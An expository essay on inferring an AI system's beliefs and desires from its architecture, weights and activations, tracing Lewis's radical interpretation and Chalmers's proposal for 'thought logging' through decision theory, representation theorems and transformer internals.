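# Computational interpretation of AI: inferring beliefs and desires from architecture, weights and activations

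## Beliefs, desires and the computational facts about a neural network

Computational interpretation is the attempt to infer what an AI system believes and desires from facts about its computation: its algorithm, weights and activations, inputs and outputs, and history. The project grew out of an older problem in the philosophy of mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) asked the same kind of question about AI systems, starting from computational facts instead of physical ones.

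The question matters in practice because people who build or depend on an AI system want to know its goals before it acts on them. Developers can inspect every number in such a system, whereas nobody can inspect Karl in that much detail. But none of the numbers is labeled "belief" or "desire", and whether a pattern of them amounts to either depends partly on what beliefs and desires are.

### Propositions and attitudes

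A proposition is the content a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in English and German. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting such a state as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. If one person believes that the shop is shut, another hopes that it is and a third doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

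An interpreter has to identify the proposition a system represents, and a list of the system's active concepts is not enough. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, but the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Order also matters, since "the bank sued the regulator" and "the regulator sued the bank" use the same concepts but describe different lawsuits.

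A system's attitude to a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. Suppose that an AI system running a city's emergency services contains a state that represents an earthquake striking the city. If the system believes that the earthquake has happened, it should send ambulances. If it wants the earthquake to happen, it is a danger to the city. It may also merely suppose that the earthquake has happened, to work out how many hospital beds the city would need, in which case it needn't do anything beyond the calculation. An instrument that detected only the represented proposition would give the same reading in all three cases.

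Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what it means for each to fail to match the world. On the usual account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out, someone with a false belief has made a mistake, but someone with an unsatisfied desire has not. The world would have to change to fit the desire.

Beliefs and desires produce action together. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. If she likes getting wet, the same belief leads to different behaviour. This was one of the standard objections to theories that tried to define each belief by the behaviour it produces, and it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a system's beliefs one at a time from its behaviour.

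Philosophers also disagree about what propositions are. On one view, they are structures built out of concepts. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The second view implies that "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are the same proposition, since both are true in every possible world, and so anyone who believes one believes the other. An interpreter who wants to attribute beliefs about simple arithmetic but not trigonometry to a system will need something closer to the first view.

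Beliefs and desires are ordinarily states of minds, and many people doubt that AI systems have minds. Chalmers therefore uses the idea of a *generalized* attitude, a belief-like or goal-like state that need not belong to a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. We can then ask what a language model believes without first settling whether it has a mind.

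### Credence and utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The usual way to interpret this number is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is.

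Having a high credence in something may not be the same as believing it. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. Yet she may flatly believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. If these cases are what they seem, a system can represent a proposition as highly probable without believing it.

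Utility is a number that measures how strongly a subject desires an outcome relative to other outcomes. Unlike credence, it has no natural scale. Lewis let its zero and unit be arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so only comparisons between outcomes are meaningful.

Decision theory combines credences and utilities to give each action an expected utility. This is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the action will lead to it. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For example, suppose a walker has a credence of 0.3 in rain. She gives a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 8 to a walk with one in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

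A second walker thinks rain much less likely, with a credence of 0.1, but hates getting soaked and gives it a utility of −20. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, as it does for the first walker. The two walkers have different beliefs and desires, yet both prefer taking the umbrella by the same margin. More observations would help, since the two would differ in other choices. But the example shows why an interpreter cannot work out beliefs first and desires later.

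### Active and stored attitudes

At any given moment, a person is not thinking about most of what she believes. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. This belief is *dispositional*, meaning that it is stored and can become active. When he judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the attitude is *occurrent*, meaning that it is active at that moment. Desires can also be dispositional or occurrent.

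The common picture of a dispositional belief as a record in memory, and an occurrent belief as that record in use, is too simple for some cases. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, in some sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is implausible that a brain stores a separate record for each. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually reply that the subject can quickly derive the rest from what she has stored. So a subject may believe a proposition even if her brain, or its network, has no dedicated record for it.

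In a neural network, Chalmers suggests, activations encode the occurrent attitudes and weights encode the dispositional ones. Both terms need some explanation.

### How a transformer language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training produces these weights in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and human rankings of answers, to turn a system that continues text into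 one that holds a conversation.

The dominant design for such networks is the transformer, which underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of networks. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. At the start, the vector encodes the token's identity and its position in the text. It then passes through the layers one after another. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, and each token position has its own. Chalmers puts the vector's length in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at over 10,000 numbers.

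Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings information to a position from that position and the ones before it, and takes more from those that are relevant. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it". The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each adds its result to what is already there, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and altering language models, expresses this in two equations, which in simplified notation are:

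middle = x + attention(x)

next = middle + feed-forward(middle)

Here *x* stands for the residual streams entering the layer, and *next* for the streams leaving it. Every step is an addition, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the blocks added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular component contributed to a particular output.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system chooses a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

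The activations are all the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, including the residual stream. They also include a transformer's "attention weights", which determine how much each position draws on the others, because the network computes these afresh for each input. While a model is in use, its structure and weights normally stay fixed. The context, which holds any initial instructions and the conversation so far, grows by one token at each step. Each new token brings new activations and new output probabilities. The activations at earlier positions stay the same, because no position attends to later ones. Later positions can still draw on these earlier activations.

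This last detail complicates Chalmers's pairing of weights with stored attitudes. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that the key is in the chest, talks about other things for an hour, and then asks where the key is. The model can answer. Whatever state made the answer possible went unused for an hour, so it looks dispositional, but it cannot be in the weights, which were fixed before the conversation began. The pairing works well for general knowledge, such as the capital of France, but information from the conversation must be stored in the context and the activations computed from it.

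It also raises the question of whose beliefs these are. Thousands of conversations can run at once on the same weights, and only one of them contains the remark about the key. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

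A language model's output probabilities concern which token comes next. A probability of 0.9 for the token "Paris" should therefore not be treated as a credence just because it is a number between 0 and 1. A model continuing a piece of fiction, for example, may give a high probability to a sentence that is plainly false. It is also a mistake to infer that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason or do anything similar. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does, and post-training has other objectives.

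### Three starting points for an interpreter

Philosophers have disagreed about which facts an interpreter may use. W. V. Quine allowed only behaviour in observable circumstances. In 1960 he imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator can point at things, say the word and see whether the speaker agrees. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the speaker's agreement cannot show whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because every occasion that fits one also fits the other. Quine concluded that no further fact settles which meaning is correct.

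His student Donald Davidson also relied on behaviour, but gave the interpreter the larger task of working out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" may mean green by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading and stick to it. Daniel Dennett extended the behavioural approach beyond speakers with the *intentional stance*, his term for treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. On his view, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that such predictions capture well, and he accepted that a good enough chess machine would have beliefs.

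Lewis gave his interpreter far more information. The physical facts about Karl include how he moves and what light and sound reach him, but also the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his physical history, and how all of this would have gone under other conditions. No one could gather them all, and Lewis was clear that he was not describing a real-life task. His question about Karl's beliefs and desires was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise it.

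Chalmers's computational facts go beyond behaviour but leave out most of the physics, such as the voltages in the chips. They cover a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he adds relevant facts about the environment. Researchers with full access to a model can obtain nearly all of these facts, which brings Lewis's thought experiment much closer to something they could carry out.

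How much the facts inside a neural network matter depends on one's view of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. People who think belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour will say he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. Those who think belief requires an internal representation with the right role will want to look inside his head before they agree. For a language model, activations are useful on the first view mainly for predicting how the model would behave in untested conditions, while on the second they could settle whether it has the belief.

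Researchers often use probes and interventions to study the inside of a network. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An *intervention* is a change they make to weights or activations to see how it affects the output, for instance whether the verb still agrees with its subject after they erase that information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

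Neither tool guarantees that what it finds is a belief or a desire. A probe may recover the proposition that an earthquake has struck without showing whether the system believes it or supposes it. A record of choices may fit several combinations of credence and utility, as it did with the two walkers. Which attributions of belief and desire does each kind of fact support?

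## Lewis's method for getting from physical facts to beliefs and desires

A physical description of Karl doesn't mention beliefs or desires. Lewis derived them from that description using principles that nearly everyone accepts about people, such as that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want. On his view, the correct interpretation of Karl is the one under which he best fits those principles.

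### The problem of 1974

Lewis used *P* for all the physical facts about Karl, past, present and counterfactual. The interpreter has to work out three things from *P*. *Ao* lists Karl's beliefs and desires in our language, each with a degree and a time. *Ak* lists the same beliefs and desires in Karl's language. *M* gives the meanings of his sentences, mainly by stating the conditions under which each is true.

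In Lewis's examples, Karl speaks Pig Latin. If Karl believes that snow is white, Ao includes that belief. Ak includes the fact that he could use "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express something he believes, which an interpreter could know without knowing what the sentence means.

Lewis asked how far P determines Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, not how anyone could discover them. He assumed that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in any of the three. So if P and all the right principles are compatible both with Karl's liking his job and with his not liking it, then on Lewis's assumption there is no further fact for the interpreter to find.

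The principles come from what Lewis called our general theory of persons. The theory defines belief, desire and meaning, because a set of states counts as a person's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory. It also describes human beings, nearly all of whom have states that conform. Lewis kept scientific discoveries out of the theory because he thought everyone who talks about belief shares the concept, so an interpreter who built specialist findings into it would be changing the subject.

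### Six principles

The principle of *Charity* is that Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, by our lights. A crude version would simply give him our own opinions. Lewis preferred to allow for Karl's circumstances. If all Karl's teachers told him that tomatoes are poisonous, the interpreter should credit him with that mistake, since we would have made it too. More exactly, some single method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some single set of basic values should likewise lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires and from his beliefs to roughly his. The word "roughly" leaves room for upbringing, which may have taught Karl to like raw eel. (Researchers who train a probe on sentences that they have labelled true or false themselves rely on a simple form of Charity.)

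*Rationalization* connects Karl's attitudes with his behaviour. If his arm goes up at noon, we should ascribe to him beliefs and desires that make it good for his arm to go up then, such as a desire for a taxi and a belief that one is passing. Lewis stated the principle in terms of decision theory: what Karl does should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could do. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bare movement. P records the path of Karl's fingers and the force they exert, but describing him as signing a cheque would already be an interpretation.

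*Truthfulness* connects attitudes with meanings. Suppose that, according to M, "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Karl should then want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears someone else say it. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and would react in the same way. Lewis regarded this pattern of mutual expectation as a convention, and thought that speaking a language is largely a matter of taking part in it.

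*Generativity* applies only to M. Karl could use infinitely many sentences, so an interpreter needs a finite set of rules for assigning their meanings, preferably simple and uniform ones. For example, if "ionlay" stands for lions in a warning, it should also stand for lions in a bedtime story.

According to the *Manifestation* principle, Karl's beliefs, as he would put them in his own words, should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive. Lewis suspected that a similar principle holds for desires but could not see how to state it.

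The *Triangle* principle requires the two lists of attitudes to agree. If "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" means that snow is white, and Karl has a credence of 0.9 in the Pig Latin sentence, then he has a credence of 0.9 that snow is white.

### The order of solution

Lewis favoured working out Karl's beliefs and desires before the meanings of his sentences. The interpreter first uses Rationalization and Charity to fill in all of Ao, taking from P both Karl's movements and the evidence that has reached his senses. At this stage she treats Karl's speech like any other behaviour, such as reaching for a cup. She then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to find meanings for his sentences that fit the attitudes she has already given him, and derives Ak using the Triangle principle. Manifestation needs no separate step, because Lewis expected any solution that meets the other requirements to meet it too.

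He contrasted this with a procedure based on Davidson's work, in which the interpreter makes a first guess at Karl's beliefs by Charity and uses his speech to find out which sentences he believes. She then adjusts beliefs and meanings together until they balance. After that, she revises his desires to fit his behaviour, and she repeats the cycle if the revision upsets an earlier step. Lewis thought that this relied too much on language, since Karl's nonverbal behaviour never constrains the beliefs she assigns him. If neither procedure worked, the imaginary interpreter could always try every complete solution and keep the ones that fit, because she knows all the physical facts and has unlimited patience.

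The order matters for any subject whose behaviour is mostly text. An interpreter who follows Lewis first attributes attitudes to the subject without assuming that its sentences report its beliefs. She then uses those attitudes to establish whether the sentences do report its beliefs.

### Fit

Lewis came to think his 1974 account was "too behaviouristic". In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) reconstructs the later version from papers and letters, and blames the original article for much of the confusion about Lewis's view. In the 1974 article, the interpreter assigns beliefs and desires directly to Karl, whereas in the later version she assigns them to physical states inside him, based on the typical causes and effects of those states.

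In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis drew these causal roles from folk psychology, the largely tacit theory we share of how minds work. It associates each mental state with a typical causal role. Pain, for instance, tends to prevent undivided attention to anything else. "Pain" then means whatever state typically fills the role of pain, and science can find out which state that is. Since the role of one mental state involves others, Lewis defined them all together, each by its place in the network. The definitions leave open what the states consist of. Lewis mentioned neural activity, currents on a silicon chip and an enormous assembly of jangling beer cans, and allowed that there might soon be artificial intelligences in which very different states fill the same roles.

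Propositions serve as labels in this scheme. Elliott compares them to the numbers on a thermometer. We assign numbers to temperatures so that hotter temperatures get higher numbers, but a temperature does not represent a number. In the same way, the interpreter labels an inner state with a proposition to keep track of its causes and effects. Lewis usually labelled the subject's whole system of beliefs and desires at once, because he thought folk psychology gives little guidance on how the system divides into parts. An interpreter who agrees will not assume that each belief has its own location in a brain or a network.

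*Principles of fit* connect labels with causal roles. Lewis gave several examples in 1983. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. If round things before the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round, and it should typically lead to a belief that something round is there.

He also gave a simplified mathematical model. In Elliott's notation, the interpreter labels Karl's state with a pair of functions, P and U. (From here on, P is a probability function and no longer the body of physical facts.) P gives each possible world a probability, and U gives each world a number for how much Karl values it. When Karl receives evidence e, his state should change to one with the label P(·|e), in which worlds that conflict with e have probability zero and the rest keep their relative proportions:

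P(w|e) = P(w) / P(e), for every world w in which e is true

U stays the same. The value to Karl of doing b after receiving e is then an average of U over the worlds where b and e are both true:

value of b after e = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | b and e) × U(w)

P and U fit Karl if each e he could receive would put him in a state that causes a behaviour that has, or ties for, the highest value.

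The phrase "for every e he could receive" matters because it includes evidence Karl never actually receives. In the 1974 version, Charity dealt with Karl's evidence and Rationalization with his behaviour, and some readers treat them as two separate tests. Elliott objects that such tests leave out most of what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. For example, Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw one, even if he never does see one. His actual evidence and behaviour would then show no sign of the fear.

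Lewis did not think that real people calculate like this. He took the model as an idealisation of what folk psychology requires, which is that people are roughly rational. Elliott points out that the best interpretation therefore need not be the one that makes Karl as rational as possible. If Karl locks himself out, an interpreter could make this rational by attributing to him a secret wish to spend the night outside, but it would be better to say that he forgot his keys.

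### Two interpretations of an umbrella

Even a perfect fit can leave the interpreter with a choice. Suppose that Karl takes an umbrella whenever

p × a > (1 − p) × b

where p is his credence that it will rain, a is the value to him of staying dry if it does, and b is the cost to him of carrying an umbrella if it doesn't.

On a low-credence interpretation, p is 0.2, a is 10 and b is 2, so Karl thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. The left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so he takes the umbrella. On a high-credence interpretation, p is 0.5, a is 4 and b is 3.2, so he thinks rain is as likely as not, minds getting wet less and finds umbrellas more of a nuisance. The left side is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, so he takes the umbrella by the same margin.

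New evidence does not separate the two interpretations if both give it the same likelihoods. Suppose Karl hears a forecast of clear skies, and on both interpretations he gives such a forecast a probability of 0.4 if rain is coming and 0.8 if it is not. Updating multiplies the left side by 0.4 and the right side by 0.8, then divides both by the probability of the forecast. The division doesn't change which side is larger. So on both interpretations Karl is in effect comparing 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 with 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, and he leaves the umbrella at home. His credence in rain is now one ninth on the low-credence interpretation and one third on the high-credence one, but we can't tell from his choice which credence he has.

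Karl's bets on the weather can't show which interpretation is right either. Suppose he will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains. His credence in rain should then be 0.2, provided that a dollar is worth as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. The high-credence interpretation can drop that assumption. Let every gain or loss matter to Karl 0.4 times as much in the rain, and 1.6 times as much in dry weather, as it does on the low-credence interpretation. (These are the factors that turned 10 into 4 and 2 into 3.2.) The ticket's prize is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to him, as it is on the low-credence interpretation, and losing the price of the ticket also matters as much to him on average. So he will pay at most 20 cents on both interpretations. The two walkers in the earlier example would have chosen differently in other situations, but these two interpretations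 imply the same choices about umbrellas and the same bets on the weather.

Lewis had an argument for the same conclusion that works for any subject. Two worlds are equivalent if Karl receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Fit depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and on the average utility within the group, so the interpreter can swap the probabilities and utilities of worlds inside a group without reducing fit. For example, a sensible interpretation might have Karl expect a pleasant, orderly world and dread an equivalent one where everything he never observes is horribly nasty. Swapping the two worlds' probabilities and utilities gives a perverse Karl who expects the nastiness, or longs for it, but who would behave exactly as the sensible Karl would, whatever happened to him.

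### Principles of humanity

Lewis concluded that fit must be supplemented by *principles of humanity*, which limit what we can reasonably interpret someone as believing or wanting, given the life he has lived. These principles create presumptions that other evidence can override. They could break the tie in the umbrella example. If it has rained on about one in five such mornings in Karl's life, we would expect someone who learns from experience in the ordinary way to have a credence of 0.2. It would also be strange for a dollar to be worth four times as much to him in dry weather as in the rain. The principles therefore favour the low-credence interpretation, although it fits his behaviour no better than its rival.

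Lewis sketched a few presumptions of this kind. Some concern basic desires. For example, wanting a saucer of mud for no further purpose would be unintelligible. Others concern what people find plausible before they have evidence, and so which theories they will readily accept when a prediction comes true.

Lewis also held that some contents are less eligible than others because they involve unnatural properties. Philosophers call a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but Karl should count as expecting the next one to be green rather than grue. For the same reason, he should count as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if he wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was.

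In Saul Kripke's example, *quaddition* gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but the answer is always 5 if either number exceeds some bound. If Karl has never dealt with a number above the bound, everything he has done so far is compatible with an intention to quadd. Asking what he would do with larger numbers won't always help, since he might give up and complain that the sums are too hard. Lewis answers that adding is the more natural thing to intend, so Karl intends to add unless something counts against it. He could intend to quadd, but only by doing something unusual, such as resolving to quadd from tomorrow to tease philosophers.

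Lewis held that an interpretation is right partly because it assigns reasonable content, just as it is right partly because it fits behaviour. He did not derive these presumptions, such as that people seldom think about grue, from prior findings about what people think.

Two weaknesses limit where the method can be applied. First, Lewis never worked the principles out, and the few examples above cover most of what he wrote about them. Second, they are principles of *humanity*. Elliott takes the shared basic values of the 1974 paper to be values that human beings share, and has no doubt that Lewis would have allowed different ones for Martians. An interpreter of an AI system cannot assume that it shares human values such as a distaste for mud. She needs some other reason to prefer one of two interpretations that fit equally well, and it isn't obvious what that reason would be.

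### Representation theorems

Decision theorists have tried to recover credences and utilities from preferences alone. A *representation theorem* is a proof that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then there is a probability function and a utility function on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A typical axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms of Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem also guarantee that there is only one such probability function, and only one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit. If a theorem like this applied to Karl, his preferences would rule out all but one interpretation.

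In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the most compelling case for radical interpretation, which they associate with Lewis and Davidson, depends on such theorems and fails. Each theorem they examine has at least one of three defects: it does not settle what the subject believes, it has axioms that no real person satisfies, or it requires information that the interpreter could not get from the physical facts.

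Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not generally determine a subject's beliefs from her preferences. Unless there is no limit to how desirable things can be for her, her preferences determine only products of probability and utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a subject, Karla, who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career. The other replaces London with Copenhagen. Karla may well think the Copenhagen proposition more likely. But if her preferences satisfy only the Bolker–Jeffrey axioms, they can fit both a probability function that makes the Copenhagen proposition more likely and one that makes the London proposition more likely.

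Savage avoided this result by assuming much more. For every possible consequence, his theorem requires an act that would have that consequence however the world turned out. Later work by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the requirement to two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. If Karla believes a meteorite might soon kill everyone, there must be an act that has the same consequence whether that happens or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Nobody can perform such an act, and Karla is unlikely to think she can.

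Other theorists add to the facts their theorems start from. Richard Bradley's theorem uses preferences between conditionals, such as preferring to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken rather than that there will be beer if it is beef. The interpreter can see whether Karla chooses chicken with wine over beef with beer, but cannot set up a choice that would reveal Karla's preference between the two conditionals. The decision theorist James M. Joyce started with facts about which propositions the subject believes more strongly, but those are among the facts the interpreter is trying to find.

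Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on any of these theorems. Their strong axioms are meant to guarantee that only one interpretation fits the subject's preferences. Lewis did not need preferences alone to determine the interpretation, because he also used evidence and the reasonableness of contents. Even for an ideally rational Karl, he needed only preferences that fit at least one coherent set of credences and utilities, which is a far weaker condition.

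Elliott argues that Lewis also didn't think an interpreter could infer preferences directly from choices. Suppose that Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in his lane. His first preference is to change lanes, his second is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his third is to stop. To test whether he prefers continuing to stopping, the interpreter imagines removing the option of changing lanes. But Karl must find out that he can't change lanes, or he will simply try to. If he does find out, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and stop. He would then choose the opposite of what he originally preferred, because the test changed his beliefs.

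Elliott has the stronger case on the history. Lewis's 1974 paper refers readers to Jeffrey's book for an exposition of decision theory but does not appeal to a representation theorem. Still, there is some basis for associating Lewis with such theorems, because in a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, he named the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles as a source of his ideas.

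The philosophical dispute is harder to settle, because ruling out rival interpretations now depends on evidence and humanity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that appealing to evidence can help, because to know what Karla should believe after an experience, the interpreter must already know what the experience was of and what Karla believed beforehand. Elliott replies that the interpreter can solve for experiences, beliefs and desires together, since each constrains the others. That removes the circularity, but it doesn't show that there is only one solution. In the snow example, if Karla has often read that winters are colder in Copenhagen, humanity favours the interpretation on which she expects snow there. If nothing in her experience bears on the question, Lewis's sketch gives the interpreter no reason to choose one interpretation over the other.

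### Interpretation by kind

In a postscript to the 1974 article, published in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had been wrong to consider Karl on his own. His example was a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this type. Suppose a factory defect leaves one calculator able to get into the same hardware state, but without the state's usual effects. Nobody who studied this machine in isolation would have reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis thought we would still be right to say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state is in 58Cs in general.

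Lewis treated people in the same way. The interpreter looks for the scheme for assigning attitudes to physical states that does best across Karl's whole kind, including its members as they might have been. Karl then has whatever attitudes the scheme assigns to the states he is in. He might believe himself a fool even though nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people. A totally paralysed person can therefore have a rich mental life, and even a madman can have mental states whose causes and effects are thoroughly disordered. Such cases must be exceptions, as with the calculators. If most calculators of the type behaved like the defective one, the state would no longer be the state of having that number in the register.

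Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant. If human brains turned out to differ greatly in their wiring, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and versions of him that might have existed. Copies of a language model that run on the same weights are at least as alike as calculators of the same make. But if a developer trains one copy further, it is also unclear whether a state in that copy should keep the interpretation it had in the original.

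The postscripts also changed what an interpretation contains. Some beliefs are about oneself in a way that no proposition captures. Karl might think "I am a fool" but also that Karl is no fool, and conclude that he isn't Karl. Lewis took Karl's belief "I am a fool" to consist in Karl ascribing to himself the property of being a fool.

Lewis also wanted the interpretation to cover only what is in the subject's head. Pierre has heard of a pretty city called "Londres", which is London, so we say he believes London is pretty. If the name he heard had referred to Bristol, we would say he believes Bristol is pretty. Nothing inside Pierre would be different, so Lewis's interpretation would be the same in both cases.

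### When the best interpretations tie

In 1974, Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He agreed with Quine that the meanings of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them. He also agreed that if no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, several may be equally good compromises, as might happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. He wrote that if anyone proved this could happen, it would mean some principles were still missing.

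Lewis followed that rule in his later work. When he found that perverse interpretations could fit as well as sensible ones, he used the principles of humanity to exclude them. The trouble with the rule is that no example can count against it, since any tie between perfect interpretations becomes a reason to look for another principle. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to expect a better decision theory to supply the missing principle.

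In the 1983 postscript, Lewis was more relaxed about indeterminacy. He held that if several schemes are better than all the others but none of them is the single best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this is wrong in some cases. Karla may have a definite opinion about whether snow is likelier in London or Copenhagen, even if the physical facts and the principles leave it open. In that case, they argue, the attempt to derive her opinion from those facts and principles has failed. Lewis would say that she has no definite opinion. The two sides disagree about whether there could be facts about belief beyond what the best interpretations have in common.

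Lewis offered two ways of describing a subject whose best interpretations conflict. The cautious way attributes only what they agree on, and the more daring way attributes everything that any of them assigns. Suppose one interpretation gives Karl a credence of 0.2 in rain and another gives him 0.5, on both he prefers to take his umbrella, and nothing in his life favours either interpretation. On the cautious description, he prefers to take the umbrella but has no credence in rain as definite as 0.2 or 0.5. The daring description also gives him both credences at once.

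## Chalmers's change from physical to computational facts

For a neural network, the computational facts that Chalmers gives his interpreter correspond roughly to physical facts that Lewis gave his:

| Lewis's facts about Karl | Chalmers's facts about a network |
|---|---|
| How his brain is built | Structure and weights |
| His brain activity | Activations |
| The light and sound that reach him | Inputs |
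| His bodily movements | Outputs |
| His physical history | History, including training |
| What he would have done in other conditions | What the algorithm would compute from other inputs |

The system's physical make-up no longer matters. If two data centres run the same network on different chips, with the same history, inputs and surroundings, the interpreter must attribute the same attitudes to both.

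Lewis stipulated that his interpreter knows what Karl would have done in other conditions. Anyone who has a network's structure and weights can find out what it would do by running it on a new input, though she can't try every input. Chalmers also mentions a limit from the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so an interpreter who is herself an algorithm can't always identify a system's attitudes when they depend on whether the system would stop.

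Lewis wanted the interpreter to find the meanings of Karl's sentences as well as his beliefs and desires, and hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of belief and desire. Chalmers concentrates on attitudes, and is open to including others, such as intentions and suppositions, in their own right. He also allows contents that don't have the structure of a sentence, such as a mouse's map-like representation of the places around it.

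Chalmers calls the 2025 paper a rough draft, and he left notes in it to add a paragraph on radical interpretation and a section on philosophical methods. The publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* does not include a completed version.

### Thought logging

Chalmers turns the problem into an engineering challenge that he calls *thought logging*. A thought logger is a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system, plus relevant facts about its environment, and produces a running list of its attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program has four entries, which amount to this:

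- Goal: to win the game
- Judgment, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win
- Goal: to move the queen to f8
- Action: the queen moves to f8

Many chess programs print a score beside each candidate move. A score of 0.8 usually means an advantage worth about eight tenths of a pawn, not a credence of 0.8 in winning. These scores are not a thought log, because a thought logger also has to determine what the number represents and what attitude the program has to it.

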